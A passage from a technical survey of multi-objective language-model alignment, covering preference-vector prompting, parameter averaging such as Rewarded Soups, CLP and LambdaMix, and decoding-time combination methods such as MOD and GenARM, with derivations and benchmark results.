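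where n is the number of responses, R̄ their average relative score, and η a step size of 0.1 for two objectives. The last bracket compares the logarithm of the weight on objective i with its expected value under the current distribution.

Suppose there are only two responses, one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a score of 0.4, and the other with weights (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.6. The update changes α from (1, 1) to about (1.003, 0.992), which raises the average weight on the first objective from 0.500 to 0.503. These small changes add up if the model keeps doing badly at similar weights. Limits on α keep the distribution from shrinking to a single point, where training would cover only one trade-off and could jump abruptly to another.

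A low weighted reward does not always mean that the model needs more training at those weights. In the hunting example, the best available reply earns 9 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 6.6 when harmlessness has a weight of 0.7. More training on these replies could not raise the 6.6. Lee and colleagues likewise found much lower weighted rewards near balanced weights than at the extremes, and report that their adversary concentrates on near-balanced weights. It is therefore unclear why MAESTRO works well for humour and helpfulness, where a fixed preference for balanced weights did worst. Starting from a uniform distribution may help, because it includes lopsided weights early in training. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their update is a heuristic rather than an exact gradient of the minimax goal.

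The MAESTRO experiments used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, two dialogue datasets and one summarization dataset. On BeaverTails, a dialogue dataset, MAESTRO's weighted reward for harmlessness and helpfulness averaged 1.32 across the tested weights, compared with 1.12 for the next best method. Its lead was wider at each method's worst setting, 0.76 against 0.41. For humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO's worst-case score was 1.08 and the runner-up's was 0.67. The runner-up in each case was a method that merges the parameters of specialist models. MAESTRO also kept its lead when reward models not used in training scored the responses.

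MAESTRO's trade-offs were as good as or better than those of the eleven specialists, each trained for one setting of the weights. It trained in 8.95 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the specialists' total and less than half of the 18.5 to 20.4 hours that the other methods took. The search for difficult weights adds little to the training time because it needs only eight extra responses for every 64 used in training.

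On summaries, where the objectives conflict less, the method had little advantage. Its hypervolume was practically the same as the best parameter-merging method's, and among five methods it ranked third on average weighted reward and fourth on the worst case.

### Changing only the prefix

A model that has learned to follow weights might also follow them for objectives it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and, without further training, changed the prefix to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to the fine-tuned model they had started training from.

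The starting model's responses hardly changed when the weights changed. The trained model's responses covered a range four to five times as wide and traced most of a Pareto front on the new pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to follow weights given in a prompt.

This evidence is limited because both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective is new each time. The rewards also depend on style, with helpfulness favouring long, detailed answers and humour favouring brief, casual ones. A model that writes less when the weight on helpfulness falls could therefore score higher on humour without having learned anything about it. A pair that shares no objective with the training pair would be a stricter test.

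The prompt also includes a description of each objective after the weights. The description for humour is an instruction to be brief and casual and to add playful asides. When the researchers trained and tested a model without these descriptions, it covered less of the range at the extremes, even on objectives it had trained on.

### Where the weights enter the update

The weights can enter at different points in a training step, because rewards change the model's parameters through several intermediate quantities. Lee and colleagues and He and colleagues both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO learns a value estimate that predicts the reward, then computes an *advantage*, which is how much better an outcome was than predicted. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. To keep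 the steps small, PPO uses *clipping*, which stops pushing a token's probability in the favoured direction once it has changed by about 20%.

If the weights apply to the rewards, PPO uses a single combined reward and learns a single value estimate. If they apply to the advantages, as in MAESTRO, each objective has its own value estimate, and PPO adds up the weighted advantages before clipping. He et al. apply the weights after clipping, to the separate losses. The Q-learning methods weight the values when the agent chooses an action.

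Weighting the rewards and weighting the advantages would give the same update if the value estimates were perfect, because an advantage is linear in the reward. In practice, estimating a separate value for each objective produces different errors from estimating one combined value, so the updates can differ.

Weighting the losses instead of the advantages can change the update even with perfect estimates. Suppose that a token has advantages of +3 and −1 on two equally weighted objectives, and that its probability has already risen by 30%, past the clipping limit. If the advantages are combined first, the result is +1, and clipping leaves the probability where it is. With separate losses, clipping blocks only the increase from the first objective, so the second still lowers the probability.

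Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compared these options on simulated humanoid robots. The robots had to walk while following weights on five aspects of style, including energy use, arm swing and step width. The researchers used two simulation frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit. Besides the hypervolume, they measured side effects, meaning how much the other objectives changed when they varied the weight on one:

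| Framework and measure | Weights on rewards | Weights on advantages | Weights on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, hypervolume | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| ProtoMotions, side effects | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| MimicKit, hypervolume | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.290 |
| MimicKit, side effects | 0.402 | 0.350 | 0.352 |

In ProtoMotions, weighting the rewards gave about three times the hypervolume of the other options, but also the largest side effects. This was partly because the policy responded more strongly to the weights in general, but its side effects were still larger relative to the intended change. Removing the conflicting parts of the objectives' gradients before adding them performed much like weighting the losses. In MimicKit, weighting the rewards gave the smallest hypervolume and again caused the most side effects.

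A smaller test in a driving simulator gave a third pattern. Weighting the advantages produced the strongest intended response, but slightly more side effects than weighting the rewards. Weighting the losses produced the fewest side effects. Huang and colleagues conclude that no option is best everywhere.

These results may not carry over to language models. The robots earn rewards at every step, but a language model usually receives its scores only at the end of a response. Some training methods also replace the learned value estimate with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. With these methods, weighting the rewards gives the same result as weighting the advantages, unless the developer normalises each objective separately.

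## Mixing the parameters of several models

A preference vector can also set a model's parameters instead of appearing in the prompt. The simplest method is to train one specialist model per objective and average their parameters in the proportions w. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, each parameter of the new model is 0.8 times its value in the harmlessness specialist plus 0.2 times its value in the helpfulness specialist. The new model is the same size as each specialist, and changing the weights only requires averaging the parameters again.

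Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed this recipe for reinforcement learning with several rewards. It is not obvious that it should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be useless. The researchers state what the recipe needs as a condition. For every objective k and all weights w,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

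where θ_i stands for the parameters of specialist i and R_k for the average reward on objective k. A user could obtain the right-hand side by picking a specialist at random for each prompt, with probabilities w. The averaged model therefore has to do at least as well as a coin toss on every objective. According to Rame and colleagues, the main requirement is that all specialists start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. The condition does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

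They tested the recipe on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, training adapters with PPO. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The averaged models beat the coin toss and came close to a series of models that were trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards and took more compute to train. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The averages scored 0.367 and the directly trained models 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. Doubling the length of training did not make the results worse.

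The recipe worked best when the rewards were similar. In image captioning, direct training did better than averaging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others. In image generation, the averaged models got worse when the researchers added a reward that conflicted with image quality.

### Why small updates add up

Training changes the parameters in the direction of the *gradient*, which is the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For reward r_i, the policy gradient is

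$$g_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_i(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The reward enters only as a factor, so the gradient of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their gradients. Now let each specialist take one step of size η from the same starting point θ₀. Their average is

$$\sum_i w_i\big(\theta_0+\eta\,g_i(\theta_0)\big)=\theta_0+\eta\sum_i w_i\,g_i(\theta_0)$$

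The right-hand side is exactly one training step on the weighted reward. A KL penalty does not change this, because every specialist has the same penalty and the weights sum to one.

After the first step, the specialists are at different points, and each computes its next gradient there. Averaging these gradients is not the same as computing the gradient at the average. After two steps, the averaged model differs from the directly trained one by about

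$$\eta^2\sum_i w_i\,H_i\,(g_i-g_w)$$

where g_w is the weighted sum of the gradients and H_i, the *Hessian*, describes how the gradient for reward i changes as the parameters move. The difference disappears if all the rewards have the same gradient or the same Hessian.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves the corresponding result for supervised training, where one step is a full pass over the data. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that the error after several passes is of order η². It also reports that, on image benchmarks, the first pass largely determines the direction and size of the whole update, and that merging models after one pass worked as well as merging fully trained ones. Those experiments do not cover reinforcement learning.

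The common optimiser Adam breaks the additivity even in the first step. Suppose two equally weighted rewards have gradients of 1 and −0.1 for the same parameter. The combined gradient is 0.45, so training on the combined reward raises the parameter. But Adam's first step has nearly the same size whatever the gradient, so the two models trained on one reward each move the parameter equally far in opposite directions, and averaging them leaves it unchanged.

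A second argument does not depend on the number of steps, only on the distance travelled. If the specialists stay close to the starting model, the log-probability of each response is roughly a linear function of the parameters, which gives

$$\log\pi_{\theta_w}(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_{\theta_i}(y\mid x)$$

The averaged model then approximates the weighted geometric mean of the specialists, which is the best policy for w when the specialists are ideal. Rame and colleagues prove a similar approximation for the predictions of two nearby networks.

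### Where averaging fails

A specialist that has trained to its optimum has a gradient of zero there. If τ_i is its total change in parameters, this means that g_i + H_i τ_i is approximately zero, as *DisTaC* (2025) derives for supervised losses. The specialist's update therefore reflects the curvature of its reward as well as the gradient. Applying the same condition to the weighted reward gives the update

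$$\tau_w\;\approx\;\Big(\sum_i w_i H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_i H_i\,\tau_i$$

This is also an average of the specialists' updates, but unlike a plain average, it accounts for curvature by giving each specialist more weight in the parameters where its reward is sharply curved.

Take a model with only two parameters, a and b, and the rewards

$$R_1=-10a^2-b^2,\qquad R_2=-(1-a)^2-10(1-b)^2$$

The first specialist ends at (a, b) = (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). The first reward is very sensitive to a, and the second to b. With equal weights, the best model is at about (0.09, 0.91), where a is close to the first specialist's value and b is close to the second's. Its weighted reward is −0.91. But every weighted average of the specialists has a equal to b. The best of these, the midpoint, scores −2.75, and either specialist alone scores −5.5.

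Rame and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss for rewards of this form, and the example reaches it. The limit depends on the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any one parameter, which is 10 here. At equal weights, if replacing one specialist with the other reduces both objectives by the same amount, the loss is at most 17% of that amount. With a curvature ratio of 2 it is at most 3%, and with equal curvatures it is zero. Near the reference model, a KL penalty lowers the limit by adding the same curvature to every specialist's objective.

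Intermediate weights can also require a response that no specialist gives. Wang and colleagues, who developed Conditional Language Policy (CLP), illustrate this with three possible responses:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without a KL penalty, one specialist always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. The third is best at equal weights, but the specialists' behaviour doesn't show this. When the researchers ran this example, averaging separately trained models did not find the third response, but training the mixture did.

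Ideal specialists trained with a KL penalty would still contain the necessary information. If β is 0.01 and the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, each specialist gives the third response a probability of about one in 70 billion, but sampling from the geometric mean of their distributions almost always produces that response. No real training run would learn such small probabilities accurately.

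A theorem by Wang and colleagues describes when imperfect specialists can be good enough. It concerns mixing the specialists' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and the researchers treat this as a guide to mixing parameters. If each specialist is within ε of its best possible result, the mixture's shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\Big((1-\lambda)\,C_{1/2}^{\,\lambda}+\lambda\,C_{2/1}^{\,1-\lambda}+p_{\min}^{-2}\Big)\,\varepsilon$$

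Here λ is the weight on the second objective. C₁/₂ is the largest ratio of the first specialist's probability for a response to the second's, C₂/₁ is the largest ratio the other way round, and p_min is the smallest probability that either specialist assigns to a relevant response. If p_min is 0.01, the last term alone multiplies ε by 10,000. The theorem guarantees a good mixture only when each specialist assigns reasonable probability to the other's likely responses, but it does not prove that mixing fails otherwise.

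### Training the mixture itself

Separate training never tests the intermediate models that most users will get. CLP also averages parameters, but it trains the averaged model. It keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and shares the rest. All copies start from the reference model. As in prompt-conditioned training, each step draws random weights w and updates the model on the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. But CLP averages the copies in proportion to w before the model writes its response. CLP can also draw a random strength for the penalty, and it blends more of the reference model's parameters into the average when the penalty is stronger.

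If γ is the gradient with respect to the mixed parameters, the gradient for copy i is w_i γ, apart from a factor from blending with the reference model. All the copies therefore move in the same direction in each step. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first copy moves four times as far as the second, and with weights of 1 and 0, the second does not move. The copies become different because each moves furthest in the steps where its own objective has the most weight.

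Blending in the reference model also lets a user adjust the penalty after training. In a test with one fixed reward and a varying penalty, CLP did about as well as a method that runs two models and mixes their predictions, and it generated text about twice as fast.

The method has three versions, which differ in the parameters they copy for each objective. The full version copies the whole model. The attention-only version copies the attention layers, which let a token's representation draw on other tokens, and needs about 20% of the full version's extra memory. The final-layer version copies only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into scores for the next token.

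Wang and colleagues compared the three versions on summaries of news articles, mainly with a 220-million-parameter T5 model. The rewards were factual consistency with the article, word overlap with a human summary, and general quality. The consistency reward favours short summaries, and the other two favour long ones. All methods had the same total number of training steps, so with two rewards, each Rewarded Soups specialist trained for half as many steps as the CLP model.

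The full and attention-only versions largely dominated Rewarded Soups. So did a model given the reward weights in its prompt, but its results covered a narrow range, as did those of the final-layer version. With three rewards, Rewarded Soups did better at the extreme weights, where it is a model trained on a single reward, and the full version did better in between.

One article was about the disc jockey Dave Cash, who played his first record in Canada. With most of the weight on factual consistency, the full version generated "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With most of the weight on word overlap, it added a name and a station, both of them wrong. The final-layer version produced the same sentence at all three weight settings.

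The full and attention-only versions of the mixed model also learned to respond to the weights sooner, after 10,000 steps rather than the 60,000 the prompted model needed. Prompting produced nearly the same result at every setting in a 60-million-parameter model, but a much wider range of results in a 770-million-parameter one. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged summaries from the larger models, the full version's win rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of Rewarded Soups and 11.6 points higher than that of prompting. The attention-only version led by 9.5 and 16.5 points. The same pattern appeared with a three-billion-parameter model, which is still small by current standards.

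### Other mixing rules

Panacea, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a single adapter and inserts the weights into it. Wang and colleagues describe the method as embedding the weights as singular values, which are the strengths of the separate directions that make up a matrix. For each layer, the rule has the form

$$W=W_0+\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}+s\sum_i w_i\,p_i q_i^{\top}$$

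where W₀ is the frozen layer. The first sum contains directions that all preferences share, with learned strengths σ_j. The second contains one direction per objective, whose strength is the user's weight times a learned scale s. Changing w thus changes only a small part of the adapter.

Bone Soups, by Xie and colleagues (2025), averages separately trained models, but trains each on a mixture of the rewards. Suppose one model trains with reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with 0.2 and 0.8. If the effects of small updates add linearly, a user who wants weights of 0.65 and 0.35 needs coefficients of 0.75 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A user who wants only the first objective would need coefficients of 4/3 and −1/3, which extrapolate beyond both models.

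Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use the term "preference vector" for something other than w. Theirs is a difference between the parameters of two models, one trained towards a quality and one trained away from it. To train the second model, the researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses in the same data. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule is

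$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_1\,(\theta_1^{+}-\theta_1^{-})+\eta_2\,(\theta_2^{+}-\theta_2^{-})$$

The coefficients η₁ and η₂ do not have to sum to one. They set the strength of the change as well as the balance between the two qualities, and a negative coefficient reverses the corresponding quality.

With both coefficients at 1 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this method scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, while Rewarded Soups scored 1.81 and 5.57. Liang and colleagues' method refused 10% of harmless factual questions, compared with 19% for Rewarded Soups. The difference in refusals probably comes from the training algorithm. They trained their own models with DPO and those for Rewarded Soups with PPO. When they applied their mixing rule to PPO-trained models, the refusal rate rose to 70%.

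The models trained away from each quality seem to add something. Their updates had a cosine similarity of between −0.47 and −0.71 with those of the models trained towards it, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. Leaving out the models trained away from each quality lowered the Llama model's harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27. However, if the two updates are equally long, the difference between them is more than 1.8 times as long as either one, so part of the gain may come from making a larger change.

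The updates also interfere with one another. In a smaller Llama model, adding the updates for honesty and psychological support lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67, although both scores stayed above the base model's.

### One adapter per objective

LambdaMix applies the idea of training the mixture to adapters. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective its own adapter on a frozen base model. They write the preference vector as λ, and for each layer the mixed parameters are

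$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i \lambda_i\,B_iA_i$$

Each adapter is the product of a tall matrix B_i and a wide matrix A_i. The rank r is the width of B_i, here 8, and α is a scaling constant. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. All entries of B_i start at zero, so the model initially behaves like the base model at every setting.

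In each update, the same vector λ sets the mixture of adapters that writes the responses, and it also weights the rewards for those responses. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, in this case eight. The software standardises each reward within this group, adds the results in the proportions λ, and then standardises the sums across the batch. Any adapter with a non-zero weight receives the gradient of the combined reward, so it can learn from both objectives.

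Training starts with equal weights and moves towards more extreme ones. The schedule cycles through four weight vectors: the two extremes, equal weights and one random choice. The model therefore has to interpolate for most of the eleven settings tested.

There were three tasks, each with two objectives:

- answering sensitive questions helpfully and harmlessly
- solving school mathematics problems correctly while obeying two instructions about the form of the answer, such as a word limit
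- rewriting forum comments so that they keep their wording but give fewer clues about the writer's age, occupation or other attributes

The researchers used four base models for the first two tasks and the two largest for the third. They implemented most of the competing methods in the same GRPO setup. On Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.8735 for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best alternative, prompt conditioning, reached 0.7760.

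LambdaMix also responded much more strongly to the weights. Its average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the settings, compared with 0.30 for prompt conditioning and 0.16 for Panacea. Averaging two separately trained adapters gave a range of 0.51 and a hypervolume of 0.7426. TIES and DARE, two common refinements of averaging, changed that hypervolume by less than 0.005. TIES resolves sign conflicts between the updates, and DARE randomly drops most of an update and enlarges the rest.

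One test prompt was a request for manipulation techniques used in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies. With equal weights, it explained how sellers create a sense of scarcity and warned against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained how a high "original" price makes a discount look better, and still included an ethical caveat. The third reply scored higher than the second on both objectives, so individual prompts don't always follow the order seen in the average scores.

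LambdaMix needs one training run with 32,000 responses and stores 13.2 million adapter parameters on this model. Prompt conditioning uses the same number of responses and half the parameters. Averaging specialists takes twice as many responses, and a set of five specialists takes five times as many. For a fixed preference, a developer can merge the mixed adapters into the base model before generating text, but users with different preferences cannot then share the merged copy.

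### Where the gain comes from

To separate the two roles of the preference vector, Karouzos and Aletras fixed one or both at equal weights during training. They then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| What varies in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
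| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Fixing either role cut the helpfulness range from 1.93 to under 0.14. This fits how the adapters learn. With fixed reward weights, training pushes every mixture towards the same balance of objectives. If the mixture is fixed instead, only the sum of the two adapters affects the responses, so training doesn't push either adapter to specialise in one objective. On the other two tasks, varying both also gave the highest hypervolume and the widest ranges.

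In the last row of the table, a model trained with fixed weights reached a hypervolume of 0.8203, well above prompt conditioning's 0.7760. Nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over prompt conditioning therefore does not come from training on different preferences. The second adapter, which doubles the number of trained parameters, is one possible source. The much wider range does depend on varying both.

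### Reward normalisation and the Olmo exception

Standardising each reward within a group of responses had mixed effects. The table compares the hypervolume with and without this step. Both versions keep the later standardisation across the batch.

| Task and base model | LambdaMix | Without separate normalisation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful/harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.7030 | 0.7844, HoE |
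| Helpful/harmless, Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 | 0.7678 | 0.7645, task arithmetic |
| Helpful/harmless, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.8481 | 0.7760, prompt conditioning |
| Helpful/harmless, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 | 0.8271 | 0.7962, prompt conditioning |
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 | 0.5581, HoE |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.7372 | 0.5986, DARE |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.7587 | 0.6947, GRPO specialists |
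| Mathematics, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8978 | 0.8299, GDPO specialists |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | 0.4378 | 0.4293, HoE |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | 0.4552 | 0.4407, GRPO specialists |

Task arithmetic multiplies each specialist's update by a coefficient and adds the results; the coefficients need not sum to one. One kind of specialist was trained with each reward normalised separately, as in GDPO, and the other kind was not.

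Normalisation helped all four models on the first task, two of four on mathematics and neither of the two models on rewriting. The learned reward models in the first task have arbitrary scales, while the mathematics rewards already lie between 0 and 1. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that normalising such bounded rewards can shift the balance between them.

The rewriting results are the least certain because the test set contained only 111 comments. On the largest model, one LambdaMix setting without normalisation scored 0.4595 on privacy, against 0.4505 for the best specialist, a difference of one comment. The evaluator that scored privacy in the test also supplied the training reward.

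On Olmo 3 7B, the best method on both tasks was HoE, or hierarchical mixture of experts, by Li and colleagues (2026). HoE keeps trained adapters fixed and learns to route among them, rather than learning the adapters jointly. In the version that Karouzos and Aletras built, the experts are two adapters, one for each objective, and a third made by merging them. A trained router selects two of the three. Training this version takes three stages and 96,000 responses, three times as many responses as LambdaMix.

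HoE also covered a wider range of helpfulness on Olmo, 6.1 points against 3.7 for LambdaMix. A wider range did not help on mathematics with Qwen3.6-27B, where HoE's extra range lay at low accuracy and its hypervolume was smaller than LambdaMix's. HoE may have done well on Olmo because Olmo had the most room to improve. Before this training, Olmo's hypervolume was 0.37 on the first task and 0.12 on mathematics, compared with 0.69 and 0.47 for Qwen3.5-9B, so HoE's larger training budget could have mattered more there. A comparison with equal numbers of training responses would test this.

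## Combining predictions while the text is being written

A developer can also control a language model without changing its parameters. At each step, other models adjust its next-token probabilities before the software picks a token. If the adjustment depends on a preference vector, a user can change the vector's weights even halfway through a response. But several networks usually have to run for every token, whereas a mixture of parameters runs as a single model.

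### Classifiers and contrasting models

This approach began in controllable text generation. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), from 2019, attached a small attribute classifier to a frozen model. At each step, PPLM calculated how to change the model's stored activations to make the classifier more confident, shifted them slightly in that direction, and then computed the next-token probabilities. These repeated gradient calculations made generation slow.

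Later methods reweighted the tokens directly. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text will have an attribute. If h is the text so far, v a possible next token and c the attribute, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(v\mid h,c)\;\propto\;p(v\mid h)\;p(c\mid h,v)$$

Suppose a model continues "The food was" with "cold" 30% of the time and "great" 20% of the time. If the classifier assigns a positive review a probability of 10% after "cold" and 90% after "great", multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.03 for "cold" and 0.18 for "great", so "great" becomes six times as probable as "cold". With a perfect classifier, this rule produces exactly the base model's distribution over texts that have the attribute.

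GeDi (Krause et al., 2020) uses a small language model trained on control codes as its classifier. The small model runs once with the desired code and once with the opposite code. Comparing the two sets of probabilities gives the probability that the text has the desired attribute, for every possible next token at once.

DExperts, by Alisa Liu and colleagues (2021), uses two small language models instead of a classifier. One is fine-tuned on text with the desired attribute and the other on text with the opposite attribute, such as toxic comments. DExperts divides the first model's probability for each token by the second's, raises this ratio to a power that sets the strength, and multiplies the base model's probability by the result. If both small models give an ordinary word the same probability, only the final rescaling affects it.

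### Multi-Objective Decoding

Shi and colleagues extended this kind of arithmetic to preference vectors. Their method, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), runs one specialist per objective on the same text and picks the token

$$y_t=\arg\max_{v}\;\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_i(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose that, at the start of a reply to the hunting question, the harmlessness specialist gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Deer" 0.1, while the helpfulness specialist gives them 0.05 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the weighted sums of the log-probabilities are −1.01 for "Sorry" and −1.98 for "Deer", so the reply starts with "Sorry". With equal weights, the sums are −1.75 for "Sorry" and −1.50 for "Deer", so it starts with "Deer" instead.

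The formula takes the rule for combining whole responses and applies it to each token, so it assumes ideal specialists that share a reference model and penalty. The specialists also need the same vocabulary, but they can differ in size, unlike models whose parameters are averaged.

In tests with seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, MOD generally reached better trade-offs than averaging the same specialists' parameters. With three equally weighted objectives, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Policies trained directly on each weighted sum did better than MOD at balancing harmlessness and humour.

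MOD also accepts negative weights, as long as all the weights sum to one. In a safety test, changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (2, −1) lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −11.96, while helpfulness hardly changed. With weights of (5, −4), MOD still wrote coherent text, but averaging the parameters produced one word over and over. Someone can therefore use a specialist trained to be harmless to make another model more harmful.

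Shi and colleagues also combined a seven-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1% of the programming problems, against 41.7% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone. The coding model came from ordinary supervised training, so the assumption of a shared reward-training setup did not hold here.

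### Why mixing tokens is only approximate

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality. A small example shows how large the error can be, even with ideal specialists. The reference model starts with token a or token b, each half the time. After a, there are two equally likely endings, one excellent for the first objective and terrible for the second, and the other the reverse. After b, there is one ending, which is fairly good for both. With β at 1 and equal weights, the probabilities are:

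| Response | Rewards | Reference | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Token mixture | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first ending | 4, −4 | 0.25 | 0.909 | 0.0003 | 0.455 | 0.134 |
| a, second ending | −4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.134 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.731 |

Each specialist starts with the token "a" 91% of the time, because it nearly always continues to the ending that suits its own objective. The mixture therefore starts with "a" equally often. But the specialists' preferences for the endings then cancel out, and both endings have a weighted reward of zero. The best policy starts with "a" only 27% of the time. The mixture's average weighted reward is 0.09, compared with 0.73 for the best policy and 0.50 for the untrained reference model. MOD always picks the top token, so it would always start with "a" and get a weighted reward of zero.

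What the mixture lacks is the value of a *prefix*, the part of the response written so far, under the combined reward. The exact rule for the next token is

$$\pi_w(v\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)\,e^{V_w(h,v)/\beta},\qquad V_w(h)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[e^{\,w\cdot r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where h now includes the prompt, and the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the response. In the example, V_w is 0 after a and 1 after b. Token mixing instead uses the weighted sum of the specialists' separate values, which is 3.3 after a and 1 after b. This sum is never lower than V_w. It overrates prefixes that look promising to different specialists for different reasons, and it does no harm only when it overrates every possible next token equally.

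FUDGE has the same problem when it multiplies the predictions of two classifiers. Two attributes can be independent given the whole text but dependent given only its beginning. For example, after *a*, a text that does well on one objective does badly on the other.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of error in a real model. The researchers gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two sets of predictions, aiming to get the name of someone who was both. Token-by-token multiplication gave too much probability to bland continuations such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of complete continuations gave more weight to names such as Carl Sagan.

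To check which method came closer to the intended meaning, they compared each method's probabilities for 200 continuations with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-text multiplication and 0.090 for token-by-token multiplication.

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts in parallel. After each step, it adjusts each text's weight to correct for the difference between the rule that proposed the step and the intended combination. When a few texts hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops others. The result approaches the intended distribution over whole texts as the number of parallel texts grows, but each additional text requires more computation.

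### Reward models for unfinished text

Reward models could replace the specialists, but an ordinary reward model learns only from complete responses and can be unreliable on unfinished ones. Finishing the response for every candidate token avoids this problem but is slow. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested a method that sampled ten candidates and extended each by 20 tokens before choosing. It took 130.5 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.3 seconds for GenARM.

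GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under that model. Training uses ordinary comparisons and raises this sum for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Every token thus gets its own score. In one illustration, a model trained on harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". With one reward model π_i per objective, the frozen base model generates text according to

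$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,w_i/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that a reward model of this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof applies only to whole responses, so the error from mixing tokens remains. In the two-token example, ideal reward models for the two objectives both assign "a" a probability of 0.95, and the combined policy starts with "a" 95% of the time.

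GenARM performed well with a single objective. GPT-4 preferred its responses in 48% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model, and preferred the DPO-trained model's in 45%. For helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM achieved better trade-offs than averaging parameters did, and its trade-offs were comparable to those from separate reinforcement learning runs. However, the coefficient on helpfulness rose from 0 to 1 as the one on harmlessness fell from 5 to 0, so the overall strength of the guidance changed along with the balance, whereas a preference vector alone would change only the balance.

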